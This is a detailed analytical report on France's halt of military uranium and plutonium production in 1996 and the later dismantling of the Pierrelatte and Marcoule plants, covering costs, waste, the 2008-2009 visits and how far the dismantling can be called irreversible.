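Ample stocks gave France a good reason to stop production but a weaker one to destroy the plants, and the official summary of 1996 mentioned only closing them. France could have kept production capacity in reserve, as Britain did at Capenhurst after 1962 and later at Calder Hall. Chirac had described the post-Cold War calm as a "respite", which seems to favour keeping that option open.

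Bourgois presented the decision to dismantle as a sacrifice. She told NPT members in April 1998 that other nuclear powers had also ended production, but that France "has taken the risk" of dismantling its installations. She said production could not physically resume at the two sites, even if a sudden change in the international situation made it necessary. This claim was premature, since the final shut-down was only beginning and the main dismantling work at Pierrelatte did not start until 2002. But it is strong evidence of how the government wanted other states to see the decision.

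The military risk was probably smaller than she implied, because the plants would have made a poor reserve. Pierrelatte used barriers from the 1960s. Its two largest units had been idle since 1982, and the other two could make weapon uranium only with feed from Eurodif. Behar and colleagues noted that the buildings were sound but did not meet all the newer earthquake standards, which limited their reuse. At Marcoule, G1 had been shut since 1968 and G3 for twelve years, and UP1 was nearly forty years old. A government that wanted to resume production in 2010 or 2020 might well have preferred building a new centrifuge plant to restarting Pierrelatte.

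Keeping the plants ready would also have cost money, because a production plant on stand-by needs trained operators, guards and maintenance. The government did not mention upkeep in its published reasons, but the saving must have been attractive at the time. The reform cut annual spending on military equipment by about 18% from the level previously planned, and Bourgois said that France had halved its nuclear weapons budget since 1990.

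Dismantling was expensive too. Bourgois put the cost at several tens of billions of francs and called it a huge financial sacrifice. France later gave a total of 6 billion euros, or about 39 billion francs, which is in line with her figure. But the CEA would have had to clean up these contaminated plants eventually, whatever France's policy on disarmament, just as BNFL did at Capenhurst. UP1 also accounted for 5.6 of the 6.7 billion euros in the breakdown that Kanazaki reported. So only part of the cost was due to disarmament, and the 1996 decision mainly brought the work forward.

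### Did the nuclear tests play a part?

Chirac resumed nuclear testing in the Pacific soon after taking office in 1995, which caused protests around the world. The last of six tests took place in January 1996, and the fissile material announcement followed within weeks. Chirac may have been trying to repair France's reputation.

Chirac denied that there was much to repair. In TIME's *An Exclusive Talk with Jacques Chirac*, he said he had expected sharp reactions, that people had overestimated them, and that French sales abroad had not suffered. A president in the middle of such a dispute was unlikely to say anything else, so his denial doesn't settle the matter.

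France had ended plutonium production three years before the protests and closed most of Pierrelatte thirteen years before them, so the protests can't explain those decisions. They could have influenced the timing of the HEU halt, or the choice to announce it together with the closure of the test site. They could also have made the government keener to dismantle the plants promptly rather than leave them empty for decades. By October 1996 the former Socialist prime minister Michel Rocard was treating the last tests, the permanent end of testing and France's decision to sign two regional nuclear-free-zone treaties as parts of a single policy (Rocard (1996), in *Communication de M. Michel Rocard sur le désarmement nucléaire et la non-prolifération*). He thought these decisions gave disarmament great potential for consensus in France.

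The available evidence suggests that France stopped production because it had sufficient stocks, and that it could give up the plants because they were old. Diplomacy is the most plausible reason for dismantling them quickly and publicly. No official text from 1996 makes this connection explicitly, although Bourgois came close in 1998. CEA/DAM now justifies the dismantling by "strict sufficiency", the French doctrine of holding no more nuclear weapons than deterrence requires, but that doctrine would also have allowed France to keep an idle plant.

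### A moratorium and an irreversible step

In its 2010 working paper, France called the halt a "moratorium", a word Britain later used too, and called the dismantling "irreversible". Both words can be accurate, because the moratorium is a political commitment that a later government could withdraw, while "irreversible" describes what has happened to particular buildings and machines.

French officials have not always distinguished closing the production installations from renouncing production. CEA/DAM writes of the "definitive" closure of the installations, which could easily be read as a permanent renunciation of production. Bourgois was more careful in 1998, when she said only that production could not resume "on these sites". The European Union's disarmament plan of December 2008, adopted under a French presidency, also listed the measures separately: negotiations on a cut-off treaty,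 an immediate moratorium, and the dismantling of production capacity by all the states concerned.

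## How were Pierrelatte and Marcoule taken apart, and what is left?

By 2010, fourteen years after Pierrelatte last made uranium for weapons, France had removed the plant's enrichment equipment. Dismantling Marcoule is taking much longer. The graphite cores of its three oldest reactors are almost certainly still in place, and work on the UP1 reprocessing plant is scheduled to continue into the 2030s or beyond. The CEA can't finish some of the work until France has somewhere to put the waste.

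The sites differ mainly in how radioactive they are. Uranium that has never been in a reactor gives off little radiation, so people can work beside equipment that has held it. Marcoule handled irradiated fuel, which contains fission products, the fragments of split nuclei. These emit so much radiation that workers have to remove the most contaminated parts of UP1 by remote control.

### Emptying Pierrelatte

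CEA/DAM, which owned Pierrelatte, and Cogéma, which ran it, signed their first dismantling contract in May 1997. They could have treated the two lower units, idle since 1982, separately from the two that had just closed. They chose a single project for all four, which later helped a good deal with the waste. Behar and colleagues, who worked for the two organisations, gave these dimensions for the plant:

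| Unit | Floor area | Cells | Stages per cell | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51,000 m² | 60 | 8 | 480 |
| Medium | 33,600 m² | 48 | 8 | 384 |
| High | 12,700 m² | 20 | 16 | 320 |
| Very high | 22,700 m² | 57 | 16 | 912 |
| Total | 120,000 m² | 185 | | 2,096 |

A stage is one step of enrichment. It has a compressor to push the gas, a heat exchanger to cool it, and diffusers, which are the vessels that hold the porous barriers. The machines are smaller at higher enrichment because there is less gas to pump. A stage in the low unit took up about 106 square metres of floor, and one in the very high unit only 25.

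The official count of equipment destroyed is 4,000 diffusers. Behar and colleagues did not state how many diffusers each stage had, but two would make 4,192, close enough to pass for a rounded 4,000. The physics of enrichment gives a second, rougher check. One pass through a barrier can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043, where 349 and 352 are the masses of the two kinds of uranium hexafluoride molecule. To get from natural uranium, with a ratio of 0.0072, to 90% uranium, with a ratio of 9, a plant has to multiply the ratio by roughly 1,260. The smallest possible number of passes is then

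$$n = \frac{\ln 1260}{\ln 1.0043} \approx 1{,}700$$

This assumes perfect barriers and a plant that delivers no product. In theory, the most economical number for a plant that does deliver product is about twice as high. Some 4,000 diffusers working in sequence is therefore a believable figure for Pierrelatte, while 2,096 would have been rather few. If the higher figure is right, the two diffusers in each stage worked one after the other.

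Before dismantling began, workers pumped the uranium hexafluoride out of all four units and let in nitrogen to bring the pipes back to normal pressure. They chemically rinsed only the two high units, using a reactive gas that turned solid uranium deposits into compounds that would evaporate and could be pumped out. The operator did this mainly to prevent criticality, a chain reaction that could start if cutting up and moving the pipes accidentally brought enough highly enriched uranium together. Technicians then measured radiation to estimate how much uranium remained.

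Dismantling was easier because Pierrelatte had enriched only fresh uranium, so its process equipment was free of plutonium and fission products. The exception was one cell of the medium unit, which the operator had isolated after the 1982 closure to test how certain contaminants behave during enrichment. Some auxiliary buildings contained asbestos.

Until mid-2002, Cogéma designed and tested each step, from the first cuts to the destruction of the barriers, and CEA/DAM approved the steps one at a time. Only then did the large-scale work begin, employing 250 people, 150 of them subcontractors. Behar and colleagues observed that dismantling is hard to accept for people trained to design, build and run nuclear plants. Some of the plant's staff could move to Eurodif, the civil enrichment plant next door, but the project had to keep a core of experienced people.

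The teams divided each unit into a nuclear zone and a non-nuclear zone. Equipment outside the nuclear zone counted as clean, and Cogéma could sell it. French rules treated everything inside the nuclear zone as contaminated, regardless of the measurements, so even if the work produced tonnes of almost uncontaminated aluminium, the metal would be difficult to sell.

Inside the nuclear zone, workers broke the units down into pieces small enough to move and bar-coded each one. The buildings stood half a kilometre to a kilometre apart, with the cleaning workshops up to three kilometres away, so Cogéma designed special transport containers for the diffusers. Compressors, heat exchangers, valves and pipes went to two decontamination workshops, one for the low and medium units and one for the high and very high units. The diffusers went to a separate workshop, which Cogéma had installed in a maintenance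 area of the low unit.

### Crushing the barriers

In that workshop, a gamma-ray detector measured the uranium-235 in each diffuser. The operator combined this measurement with the bar code to track how much uranium-235 was at each point in the process. Workers then removed the barriers and sent the empty shells for decontamination. They crushed the barriers, mixed them with concrete, and sealed the mixture in 220-litre drums.

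The French centre for low-activity waste accepted no more than 0.1 grams of uranium-235 per litre, or 22 grams per drum, and Cogéma worked to a limit of 20. It wanted each drum as close to 20 grams as possible, to reduce the number of drums and the disposal costs. Barriers from the very high unit could carry far more uranium-235 than those from the low unit, so a computer program calculated which crushed barriers from the four units to combine. Being able to mix them was probably the biggest advantage of dismantling all four units in one project. If the CEA had dismantled the two lower units first and disposed of their barriers, it would have had much less low-enriched material to dilute the rest.

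Cogéma expected to fill about 5,000 drums with crushed barriers. At 20 grams of uranium-235 each, they would hold at most 100 kilograms. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that 1,600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium is enough for 60,000 weapons. By that measure, the drums would hold nearly four weapons' worth, but spread very thinly. The official total of 1,330 tonnes of barriers works out at about 266 kilograms a drum, so a full drum would contain less than 0.01% uranium-235 even before counting the concrete.

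Crushing also kept the barrier design secret. The barrier separates the isotopes and is the hardest part of a diffusion plant to make, because its pores have to be extremely small and even and its material has to withstand years of contact with a corrosive gas. Sawing the barriers into large pieces would have made them unusable, but anyone who obtained an intact piece could still have measured the pores and analysed the material.

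The project's terms required the dismantlers to protect the design of the equipment. CEA/DAM listed the classified information and let as few workers as possible see it, which also reduced the need for background checks. Kanazaki reported the CEA's view that even a leak about how the equipment was arranged could spread the technology. The CEA's official at the site told her that visitors were allowed in because most of the equipment had been removed.

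### What remains at Pierrelatte

By the end of 2002 the teams had taken apart 30% of the cells, or about 55 of the 185, and completely dismantled 10% of the diffusers. They planned to finish by the end of 2007, but CEA/DAM dates the end of the work on the enrichment equipment to 2010.

Besides the diffusers and barriers, workers removed 1,200 kilometres of pipes, according to France's working paper for the 2010 NPT conference. The dismantling produced 20,000 tonnes of very-low-activity waste, compared with the 14,000 tonnes Cogéma had projected seven years earlier. CEA/DAM reports that the waste has gone to permanent disposal sites. Dismantling an old plant usually produces much more waste than running it did, as ASN's *Le démantèlement des installations nucléaires de base* notes in discussing installations such as Pierrelatte and UP1. ASN was France's civil nuclear safety authority until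 a merger in 2025.

Mostly the buildings remain today. When Kanazaki walked through the low unit in 2009, she found a narrow hall 900 metres long, nearly empty except for stacks of white bags. The project first aimed for what the IAEA used to call stage 2 of decommissioning, in which the easily removed equipment is gone but the site is not yet cleared for unrestricted use. CEA/DAM and Cogéma would then decide how much further to go towards stage 3, full release.

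CEA/DAM calls the work that ended in 2010 a "first phase", which dealt with the equipment that posed a proliferation risk. The military part of the site still needed some work in 2024. ASN's annual report for that year lists individual facilities there among the dismantling projects of Orano, the company that took over from Cogéma.

### The three old reactors at Marcoule

Reactors are awkward to dismantle because neutrons make the steel and graphite of the structure radioactive all the way through, so workers can't rinse the radioactivity away as they can with a contaminated pipe. At G1, G2 and G3 the CEA therefore removed what lay outside the core and left the core for later.

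G1, which closed in 1968, has stood partly dismantled for decades. *French Atomic Energy Commission Decommissioning Programme and Feedback Experience* (Rozain, Nokhamzon and Lecomte, 2009) reports that the CEA removed equipment until 1987 and sealed the reactor block. In the 1980s the CEA used the space around the block for trial equipment to develop fuel-processing methods without radioactive material. In 2003 it blew up the 110-metre chimney.

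The other two reactors are larger. The core of G2 lies inside a cylinder 34 metres long and 20 metres across, surrounded by three metres of concrete, in a hall 55 metres high. CEA/DAM puts the graphite at 1,200 tonnes. Kanazaki, who saw a reactor of these dimensions in 2009, reported that the cooling apparatus and heat exchanger were gone but the reactor was still there. By 2010 France considered the first phase complete at all three reactors and had sent 4,000 tonnes of scrap metal from them to the disposal centre for very-low-activity waste in the Aube, east of Paris.

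The second phase was to run from 2020 to 2035. A CEA/DAM photograph from 2020 shows G2 at what the caption calls an "irreversible" stage of dismantling. The graphite is very probably still in the cylinder, because France still has no disposal site for it, although the caption uses the past tense "contained".

### Why the graphite is waiting

Graphite slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Years of neutron bombardment leave it with long-lived radioactive atoms, notably carbon-14, which takes about 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity. The graphite is only weakly radioactive compared with spent fuel, but it stays radioactive for too long to go to the existing surface centres. The CEA classes it as low-activity, long-lived waste, for which France plans a separate repository at shallow depth, although Kanazaki wrote that the reactors were waiting for a new facility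 for high-level waste.

Rozain and colleagues expected graphite disposal to be available around 2020, and the CEA timed the final dismantling of G1 to match. At the end of 2025, the national waste agency's terms for accepting such waste were still not settled, according to the CEA's *Rapport financier 2025* (2025).

The CEA could take the cores apart anyway, but it would have to build a temporary store for the graphite and move it again later. Rozain and colleagues gave this as a reason to wait. Another was that short-lived radioactivity decays in the meantime, which makes the work simpler and the waste cheaper to manage.

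But the same paper gave good reasons for not waiting. An idle reactor needs monitoring and repairs, and the people who knew how it worked retire. At G1 they already have, since anyone who operated it at twenty-five is now over eighty. Waiting for radioactivity to fall also helps less each decade, because most of the short-lived atoms in a reactor shut since 1968 have already decayed.

In the civil sector, ASN no longer accepts the lack of a disposal site as a reason to put off planning. It requires the electricity company EDF, which has its own shut-down gas-graphite reactors, to have a strategy for the graphite that works whether or not a site is available. EDF opened a demonstration facility at Chinon in 2022 to prepare for the work. The requirement does not cover the CEA's military reactors, but their graphite poses much the same problem.

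### The Célestins

Much less is public about the two Célestin reactors, which made tritium until December 2009. They used heavy water instead of graphite to slow their neutrons, so the lack of a graphite repository doesn't delay their dismantling. CEA/DAM's account of the French dismantling describes Pierrelatte, UP1 and G2 but not the Célestins.

The work should have roughly followed the CEA's usual procedure. Rozain and colleagues describe a preparatory phase, in which the operator removes the fuel, surveys the radioactivity and trains the teams, followed by dismantling, which needs a separate authorisation. Removing the fuel would have been especially important at the Célestins, where it was highly enriched uranium. It is unclear how much further the work has gone.

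### UP1

UP1, the plant that separated the plutonium, is by far the largest part of the programme. It had treated 18,600 tonnes of spent fuel when it closed in 1997, according to the CEA's *Les grandes phases d'un projet d'assainissement-démantèlement* (2013). Five of its eleven facilities stripped the metal casing from the fuel, extracted the plutonium and treated the fission products, while the other six mostly handled waste. The CEA has managed the dismantling since 2004, with the former operator as a subcontractor.

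In the chemical plant, the CEA planned to start with the parts of intermediate radioactivity and finish with the most radioactive ones, which are the dissolvers, where acid broke down the fuel, and the evaporators and tanks that held the resulting liquids. Workers rinse the equipment with chemicals before cutting it up. They tested the rinses for the fission-product tanks at a pilot workshop next door, which had processed 36 tonnes of fuel between 1974 and 1997.

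The rinsing produces more radioactive liquid, which the CEA turns into glass in UP1's own vitrification workshop, so the workshop has to keep running until the rest of the plant is clean. Even then, the CEA can dismantle only part of it, because containers of highly radioactive glass are stored in its pits. The final phase has to wait until the containers can go to a deep repository, which France has not yet opened. Dismantling the graphite reactors also depends on a waste site.

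Old waste also hinders dismantling at the workshops that stripped the fuel. Rozain and colleagues expected the workshops to reach a first stage of dismantling in 2011, with new ventilation and wiring to make them cheaper to maintain while workers retrieved the waste. They expected the rest of the dismantling to be done by 2033. As at Pierrelatte, the goal was stage 2, so the buildings would remain.

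Asbestos is harder to remove where there is radioactive contamination, as safety staff at Marcoule explained in the CEA's *Prise en compte du risque amiante par le SPR dans les chantiers*. Workers leaving an asbestos site have to shower in their protective suits to wash off the fibres. But water blocks alpha radiation, the kind that plutonium emits, so nobody can check a wet suit for contamination. Water can also carry radioactive particles through a disposable suit. Until the CEA had defined a safe method, it allowed asbestos removal in Marcoule's controlled areas only where there was no radioactive contamination.

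All this makes UP1 far more expensive to dismantle for its size than Pierrelatte. Kanazaki reported an expected cost of €5.6 billion for UP1 and €0.6 billion for Pierrelatte, although UP1's main building and an attached facility cover just under 9,000 square metres, against 120,000 at Pierrelatte.

### Schedules and costs

| Source | Pierrelatte finished | Marcoule reactors | UP1 finished | Cost |
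|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behar and colleagues (2003) | End of 2007 | | | |
| Rozain and colleagues (2009) | | Final work on G1 to start about 2020 | Chemical plant about 2018, fuel-stripping workshops 2033, vitrification workshop later | €3.5 billion set aside for UP1 |
| Kanazaki (2009) | | Work on the reactor itself put off to 2020 | 2040 | UP1 €5.6 billion, reactors €0.5 billion, Pierrelatte €0.6 billion: €6.7 billion in all |
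| France (2010) | 2010 | Second phase 2020 to 2035 | 2035 | €6 billion in all, with €2 billion already spent |
| CEA/DAM | Enrichment equipment finished in 2010 | G2 at an "irreversible" stage in 2020 | | |

Kanazaki reported in June 2009 that work on UP1 would end in 2040, but France gave 2035 the following April. The dates may cover different work. If the fuel-stripping workshops were to finish in 2033, then 2035 is a plausible date for most of UP1, and 2040 could include the vitrification workshop. CEA officials were also inconsistent about the near term. Rozain and colleagues wrote in their summary that all UP1's process equipment would be gone by 2016, but in the body of the paper they gave 2018 for the chemical plant alone.

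The difference between €6.7 billion and €6 billion is also hard to explain. France may have rounded down, used prices from another year, or left something out. The €3.5 billion for UP1 does not contradict the €5.6 billion, because it covered only the remaining work, and the CEA had already been dismantling the plant for a decade.

France's figure for money already spent presumably includes most of the €0.6 billion for Pierrelatte, where the work was nearly finished by 2010. That leaves about €1.4 billion for everything at Marcoule. Even if all of it went to UP1, France had spent only a quarter of that plant's expected cost. The working paper claimed that France had dismantled all its production facilities, but its spending figure implies that most of the work on the plutonium plant was still to be done.

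### Where the work stood in 2025

The CEA first paid for UP1's dismantling from a dedicated fund, set up in 2004 with final payments from EDF and Cogéma, which had both used the plant. The fund was meant to cover spending to 2040 and beyond, but it was underfunded and ran out in 2011. Since 2016 the state has paid for the old sites through a yearly grant of about €740 million for all the CEA's civil and military clean-up. Nearly half goes to Marcoule, according to the CEA. Marcoule's share also covers work on civil plants there, such as the Phénix reactor.

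The work has grown while the grant has stayed steady. In a 2018 presentation on the CEA's clean-up, Gorgues listed new installations to build, additional plants to dismantle and repeated delays to disposal routes. He concluded that facing these on a constant budget forced drastic choices and would raise the final cost. He put two kinds of old waste at Marcoule at the top of his list of the most urgent jobs. These were magnesium waste, presumably from fuel casings, and drums and resins from UP1. The fission-product tanks and UP1 itself came fifth.

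In May 2019 ASN and its military counterpart, the defence nuclear safety authority, accepted that the CEA could not do all the work at once and agreed that it could deal with the most dangerous facilities first. The priority was radioactive material that an accident could spread. ASN reported for 2024 that some of Marcoule's military facilities still held very large amounts of this material.

ASN also found "very significant drifts" in the CEA's schedules for retrieving old waste, even for priority jobs. Some plans had proved unworkable, and in others workers had discovered late that a facility was not in the state they expected. Many projects also share a single waste-treatment or storage facility, sometimes one that the CEA has yet to build, so one breakdown or delay can hold up several of them. These problems make 2035 look optimistic for UP1, though they don't establish a new end date.

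In its 2025 accounts, the CEA estimated the future cost of clean-up across all its sites at €44.0 billion. It expected to spend €33.8 billion of that more than ten years later. It did about €0.8 billion of work in 2025. At that rate the remaining work would take about 55 years, although the total also includes the long-term disposal and monitoring of waste.

The balance sheet shows a much smaller figure, €23.8 billion, because the CEA discounts future spending. At its rates of 4.65% interest and 1.96% inflation, a euro of work due in thirty years counts as about 46 cents today, so postponing a job lowers its recorded cost. In 2025 higher cost estimates added €819 million to the discounted total for the older installations, while schedule changes reduced it by €74 million. Before discounting, the year's revisions to costs and schedules came to €2.85 billion.

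These totals include the CEA's civil laboratories and research reactors, so they do not directly update the €6 billion figure that France gave in 2010 for Pierrelatte and Marcoule. But the CEA's undiscounted estimate for dismantling alone rose by 10% in 2025, and the estimate for UP1 probably rose too, given its old waste and unfinished tanks.

Military clean-up spending has also risen, though officials expected it to fall. The weapons programmes were to receive €78 million for clean-up and dismantling in 2020, and the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale heard that the amount would tend to decrease as the work came to an end. The CEA's defence sector drew €110 million from the dedicated clean-up funds in 2024 and €121 million in 2025.

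## What did the visits of 2008 and 2009 show?

Visitors to Pierrelatte and Marcoule could see that France had emptied enrichment halls and disabled a plutonium reactor. They could not learn how much weapon material France had made or still held. The official tour of Marcoule also left out two military reactors that were still running. In the English text of a working paper for the 2010 NPT conference, France nevertheless said that its visitors had been able to "verify" that the dismantling was irreversible.

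### From Cherbourg to Geneva

In a speech in Cherbourg on 21 March 2008, President Nicolas Sarkozy announced that he would invite international experts "to observe the dismantlement" of the two production sites (Sarkozy 2008, *French President Nicolas Sarkozy Nuclear Policy speech, 21 March 2008*). He was there to present *Le Terrible*, France's newest ballistic-missile submarine, and the speech was mainly about keeping nuclear weapons. He also said that France would cut its airborne nuclear force by a third and hold fewer than 300 warheads.

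In his next sentence he warned against naivety and said that disarmament depended on reciprocity. He then asked the other nuclear powers to commit by 2010 to an action plan that included dismantling their test sites openly and halting fissile material production at once. He did not ask them to dismantle their production plants. France and its European partners added that request in December, three months after the first visit.

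Jean-François Dobelle, France's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, circulated the speech there as an official document, France's *Letter dated 2008/03/25 from the Permanent Representative of the French Republic* (2008). The speech had a mixed reception. Iran's delegate accused some nuclear-weapon states, including France, of "fabricating every excuse" to avoid disarming, according to Reaching Critical Will (2008). Ray Acheson, who wrote that account, welcomed the reductions and the openness but pointed out that France was renewing its submarines, missiles and aircraft. Both complaints were about the arsenal, so a tour of disused plants could not address them.

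On 24 June Dobelle invited every member of the Conference to send a representative on 16 September, and New Zealand's ambassador, Don Mackay, welcomed the initiative (Reaching Critical Will, 2008). Sarkozy had spoken of experts, but an invitation to the Conference would mostly bring diplomats, few of whom were likely to know much about enrichment plants.

### Who came

More than 40 countries sent representatives. The Conference has 65 members, so perhaps twenty stayed away. France's papers for the 2010 conference gave the number of countries but did not name them, so they do not show whether India and Pakistan, which were both still producing weapon material, were represented. The Conference's 2008 session had ended on 12 September, four days before the visit, so some delegates may have been absent because they had gone home, not in protest.

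Non-governmental experts followed on 16 March 2009. The UN's summary of France's *Letter dated 2009/03/27 from the Deputy Permanent Representative of the French Republic* (2009) gives their number as more than 20. *Decommissioning, Dismantling and Disarming* (Volant and Garnier, 2012) gives it as thirty, and lists twenty journalists on the last visit, on 3 July 2009. If each country sent one person, at least 80 people saw the plants on the three dates.

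Emmanuelle Volant and Cédric Garnier ran communications for the CEA's military division and for its nuclear energy division at Marcoule, so their paper is the organisers' own account. They openly describe how the CEA arranged the visits with the foreign ministry. Its preparations included choosing the route, obtaining authorisations and "preparing messages". Volant and Garnier considered the visits a success and wrote that the G2 reactor, with its massive architecture, had especially impressed the visitors. The visitors saw what the CEA had decided to show them. This was not improper, since every host of a sensitive site plans the route and the CEA had classified equipment to protect.

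### What one visitor saw

Visitors' own accounts are scarce. The most useful is by Kanazaki, who wrote for the Chugoku Shimbun, a Hiroshima newspaper, and visited separately from the three groups. Her article first appeared on 26 June 2009, a week before the official press day. She reported that France had not previously opened the work to any journalist. The CEA did not let her take photographs inside.

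At Pierrelatte her guides took her to the low unit, the nearly empty 900-metre building. It had been idle since 1982, and the high units had gone on making weapon uranium without it until 1996, so its emptiness did not prove that France had also cleared the high units. CEA/DAM's figures suggest that most of that work was finished by the time of her visit, but she did not report seeing it. It is not clear which of the four units the official groups saw.

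Marcoule offered better evidence, because the reactor that Kanazaki saw, almost certainly G2, no longer had its cooling apparatus or heat exchanger. According to Volant and Garnier, G2 had produced 250 megawatts of heat, and its carbon-dioxide cooling circuits had contained 1,672 metres of pipe, up to 1.6 metres across. Metal plugs closed the holes in the concrete where the pipes had been. A reactor cannot run at that power without cooling, and even an untrained visitor can see that such large pipes are missing.

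The CEA kept another reactor at Marcoule closed to her. She did not name it, but wrote that people believed it to be identical to the one at Dimona, where Israel made material for its nuclear weapons. She may have meant one of the Célestins, which used heavy water as Dimona does, but G1 is also possible.

The official groups did not see the Célestins either, judging by the programme that Volant and Garnier describe, which covered only the Pierrelatte plant, G2 and UP1. The groups came to see that plutonium production had ended, but the Célestins were still running and were the only military reactors on the site that could still have produced it. France had an obvious reason to keep foreigners out of a working weapons facility, but the omission left a serious gap in the evidence.

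### "Constater" and "verify"

The claim about verification comes from *Nuclear disarmament* (2010), the English version of a paper France submitted to that year's NPT conference. The French original, *Désarmement nucléaire* (2010), uses the verb *constater*, which means to see or establish something for oneself. The word can be quite formal, and a French bailiff's official record of what he has found is called a *constat*, but the paper does not use *vérifier*, the French word for "verify".

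The translator strengthened other passages too. France described the dismantling of its Pacific test site as "ouverte" (open) to the international community, which the translator rendered as "verifiable". According to the English text, an international mission had "unrestricted access" to the site, while the French text says only that the site was opened to it. So the claim that visitors had verified the dismantling probably began as a loose translation. It matches neither Sarkozy's offer to let experts observe nor Dobelle's invitation to come and witness.

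The French text gives the dates of all three visits and says that "international experts" had observed the dismantling, although the first group were government representatives and the third were journalists. It also says that they had seen that the dismantling was irreversible. Visitors can see that a compressor is missing, but they can't see whether the state could replace it, which depends on engineering, money and time.

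The claim was also premature for UP1, where the CEA expected work to last until at least 2035. The CEA still uses similar language in its exhibition panel *Le démantèlement définitif de la composante nucléaire terrestre* (2026), where one photograph shows ambassadors visiting the "dismantled" UP1 and another shows the "dismantled" G2 in 2008. The main text is worded more carefully, saying that France invited visitors to see how far the dismantling had progressed.

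### What a guided visit can establish

A visitor who finds an enrichment hall empty can be confident that it contains no working cascade of enrichment stages, because an operator could hardly disguise even one of Pierrelatte's larger units for an afternoon. Diplomats can judge this as well as engineers can.

Much of what other governments would want to know about the French halt was not visible from the route:

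- **Where the equipment went.** An empty hall looks the same whether its owner has scrapped the machines or stored them. An inspector could have followed them through Cogéma's bar codes and uranium measurements, but neither Kanazaki nor the CEA's communications staff mention visitors seeing those records.
- **How much France had produced.** The operating dates give only a rough idea, and for Kanazaki's building even the dates were wrong.
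- **How much it still had.** France told the 2010 conference that it had no fissile material beyond its defence requirements, but gave no quantity.
- **What other plants were doing.** Eurodif and La Hague were both still operating.
- **What France would do later.** A visit in 2009 could not show what would happen in the same building, or in a new one, in 2019.

The visitors to G2 were close to evidence of its past production, because the reactor block still held its graphite. Neutrons change the trace elements in graphite, so physicists can use samples of it to estimate how much plutonium a reactor made over its lifetime. With samples and access to the operating records, a specialist team might have produced an independent estimate of G2's output. But this would have helped other states calculate the size of the French stockpile, which is probably reason enough for France not to have offered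 the samples and records.

### How an inspection differs

| | The French visits | An IAEA safeguards inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Access | By invitation, along a route the CEA chose | Under a legal agreement that gives inspectors defined rights |
| Measurement | None reported | Inspectors count, weigh and sample nuclear material |
| Records | The host's explanations | Inspectors compare the operator's accounts with their own measurements |
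| Repetition | One day for each group | Inspectors return, and can leave seals and cameras in between |
| Findings | France reported on its own visits | The IAEA draws its own conclusions |

France informed the Conference on Disarmament of the first two visits by letter, then submitted France's *Nuclear disarmament* (2009) to an NPT meeting that May, with a title that described the visit as "a concrete step by France". France had shut the plants, and it also chose the route, invited the guests and told other governments what they had seen. Its account may be accurate, but a sceptical government had no independent report to read.

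A right of access also makes a refusal informative. The same exhibition by the CEA (2026) includes a photograph of David Kay, an IAEA chief inspector, in Iraq in June 1991, talking to military officials who had just denied his team entry. Iraq had to admit inspectors after the Gulf War, so its refusal was evidence that something was wrong. The CEA had no obligation to let Kanazaki into a reactor, so when it kept her out, she could conclude only that France considered the place sensitive.

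Iraq also shows the limits of inspections. It had joined the NPT and still evaded the treaty's controls, as the IAEA found after the war. Regular inspection of the plants a state declares can miss work that it hides elsewhere. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008) therefore has one chapter on shut-down production plants and another on challenge inspections at military sites, which inspectors request when they suspect a violation. Even a thorough inspection of Pierrelatte would have revealed little about material that France kept elsewhere.

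### In defence of the visits

France was not obliged to open its plants, because no cut-off treaty existed to give inspectors a mandate to check the halt. Before 2008, other governments had relied largely on what French officials told them. France's 2010 claim to be the only nuclear-weapon state to have opened its former production plants to the international community was slightly too strong, because Britain had made Calder Hall liable to IAEA inspection after its own halt. But Britain had not taken diplomats from forty countries around the plant.

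Britain published the size of its fissile stocks. France kept its stocks secret but published a ceiling for its warheads and let outsiders into its old plants. Stock figures like Britain's are more useful to a foreign government estimating how many weapons a country could build, while visits are more useful to one worried that Pierrelatte might secretly restart.

France also had a good reason to keep the tours superficial. The guests came from dozens of countries, some of which might have wanted to learn how to build a diffusion plant. A few IAEA inspectors, bound to confidentiality, can see much more than a large group of ambassadors and reporters, so by inviting a wide audience France limited what it could show.

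France could have offered something in between. From 1996 to 1998, it had let an international mission study the environmental effects of its tests at its Pacific test site, and the work led to an IAEA report. A similar team at Pierrelatte could have seen all four units, checked a sample of the bar codes against the waste drums, and published its findings without describing the barriers. The subject would have been more sensitive than contamination in the Pacific, but other governments would have had a report that France had not written.

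The CEA later made the tours permanent. In April 2011 it opened a showroom inside G2, with a model of the reactor and some unused compressors and diffuser tubes from Pierrelatte. Guides take groups of up to 30 around it in 40 minutes to an hour, according to Volant and Garnier. The permanent tours allow some repeat observation, though only of this reactor. The exhibition is on the old loading platform in front of the reactor block, so returning visitors would have a good chance of noticing any attempt to put the reactor back into service.

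## When is a dismantled plant beyond restarting?

A plant is beyond restarting once its owner would have to build a new one to resume production. In a March 2024 working paper for the University of York, Patrick O'Sullivan writes that a restart is fairly easy just after a shutdown and gets steadily harder as staff leave and equipment is lost. He considers a shutdown practically irreversible once the owner has removed or destroyed the essential equipment.

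The IAEA uses the same test to decide when to end safeguards on a civil plant. Its Additional Protocol distinguishes a closed-down plant, where work has stopped and the nuclear material has been removed, from a decommissioned one, whose essential equipment has also been removed or made unusable. Routine inspections end only once a plant is decommissioned, and the protocol still lets inspectors return to confirm its condition.

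The protocol also lists the specialised equipment whose export governments must report, which is a good guide to what is essential. For a reactor, the list includes the vessel around the core, the fuel-loading machine, the control rods and the pumps that drive the coolant. It also includes very pure graphite. A diffusion plant needs barriers, the housings that hold them, compressors and heat exchangers. A reprocessing plant needs machines to chop up the fuel, dissolvers, and extractors that separate plutonium and uranium from the waste. Halls and chimneys, though conspicuous, are not on the list.

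### Barriers that build up with time

A plant also gets harder to restart as it sits idle. Seals perish and pipes corrode. The firms that made a 1960s compressor close or move on to other products, so each spare part becomes a special order. Operators retire, and some of what they knew was never written down. A regulator would judge the restarted plant by today's safety rules, which Pierrelatte's buildings did not fully meet even in 2003.

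These barriers hinder a restart but don't necessarily prevent one. North Korea froze its nuclear complex at Yongbyon from 1994 to 2003, during which one building needed for making reactor fuel decayed so badly that the operators abandoned it. By 2007 they had put together a makeshift replacement in another building, using a different chemical process, according to Hecker (2008), in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People’s Republic of North Korea (DPRK)*. The replacement had a small capacity and had not entered full operation. The decay therefore delayed North Korea and reduced its output, but did not rule out a restart. A government that badly wanted plutonium could also relax its own safety rules.

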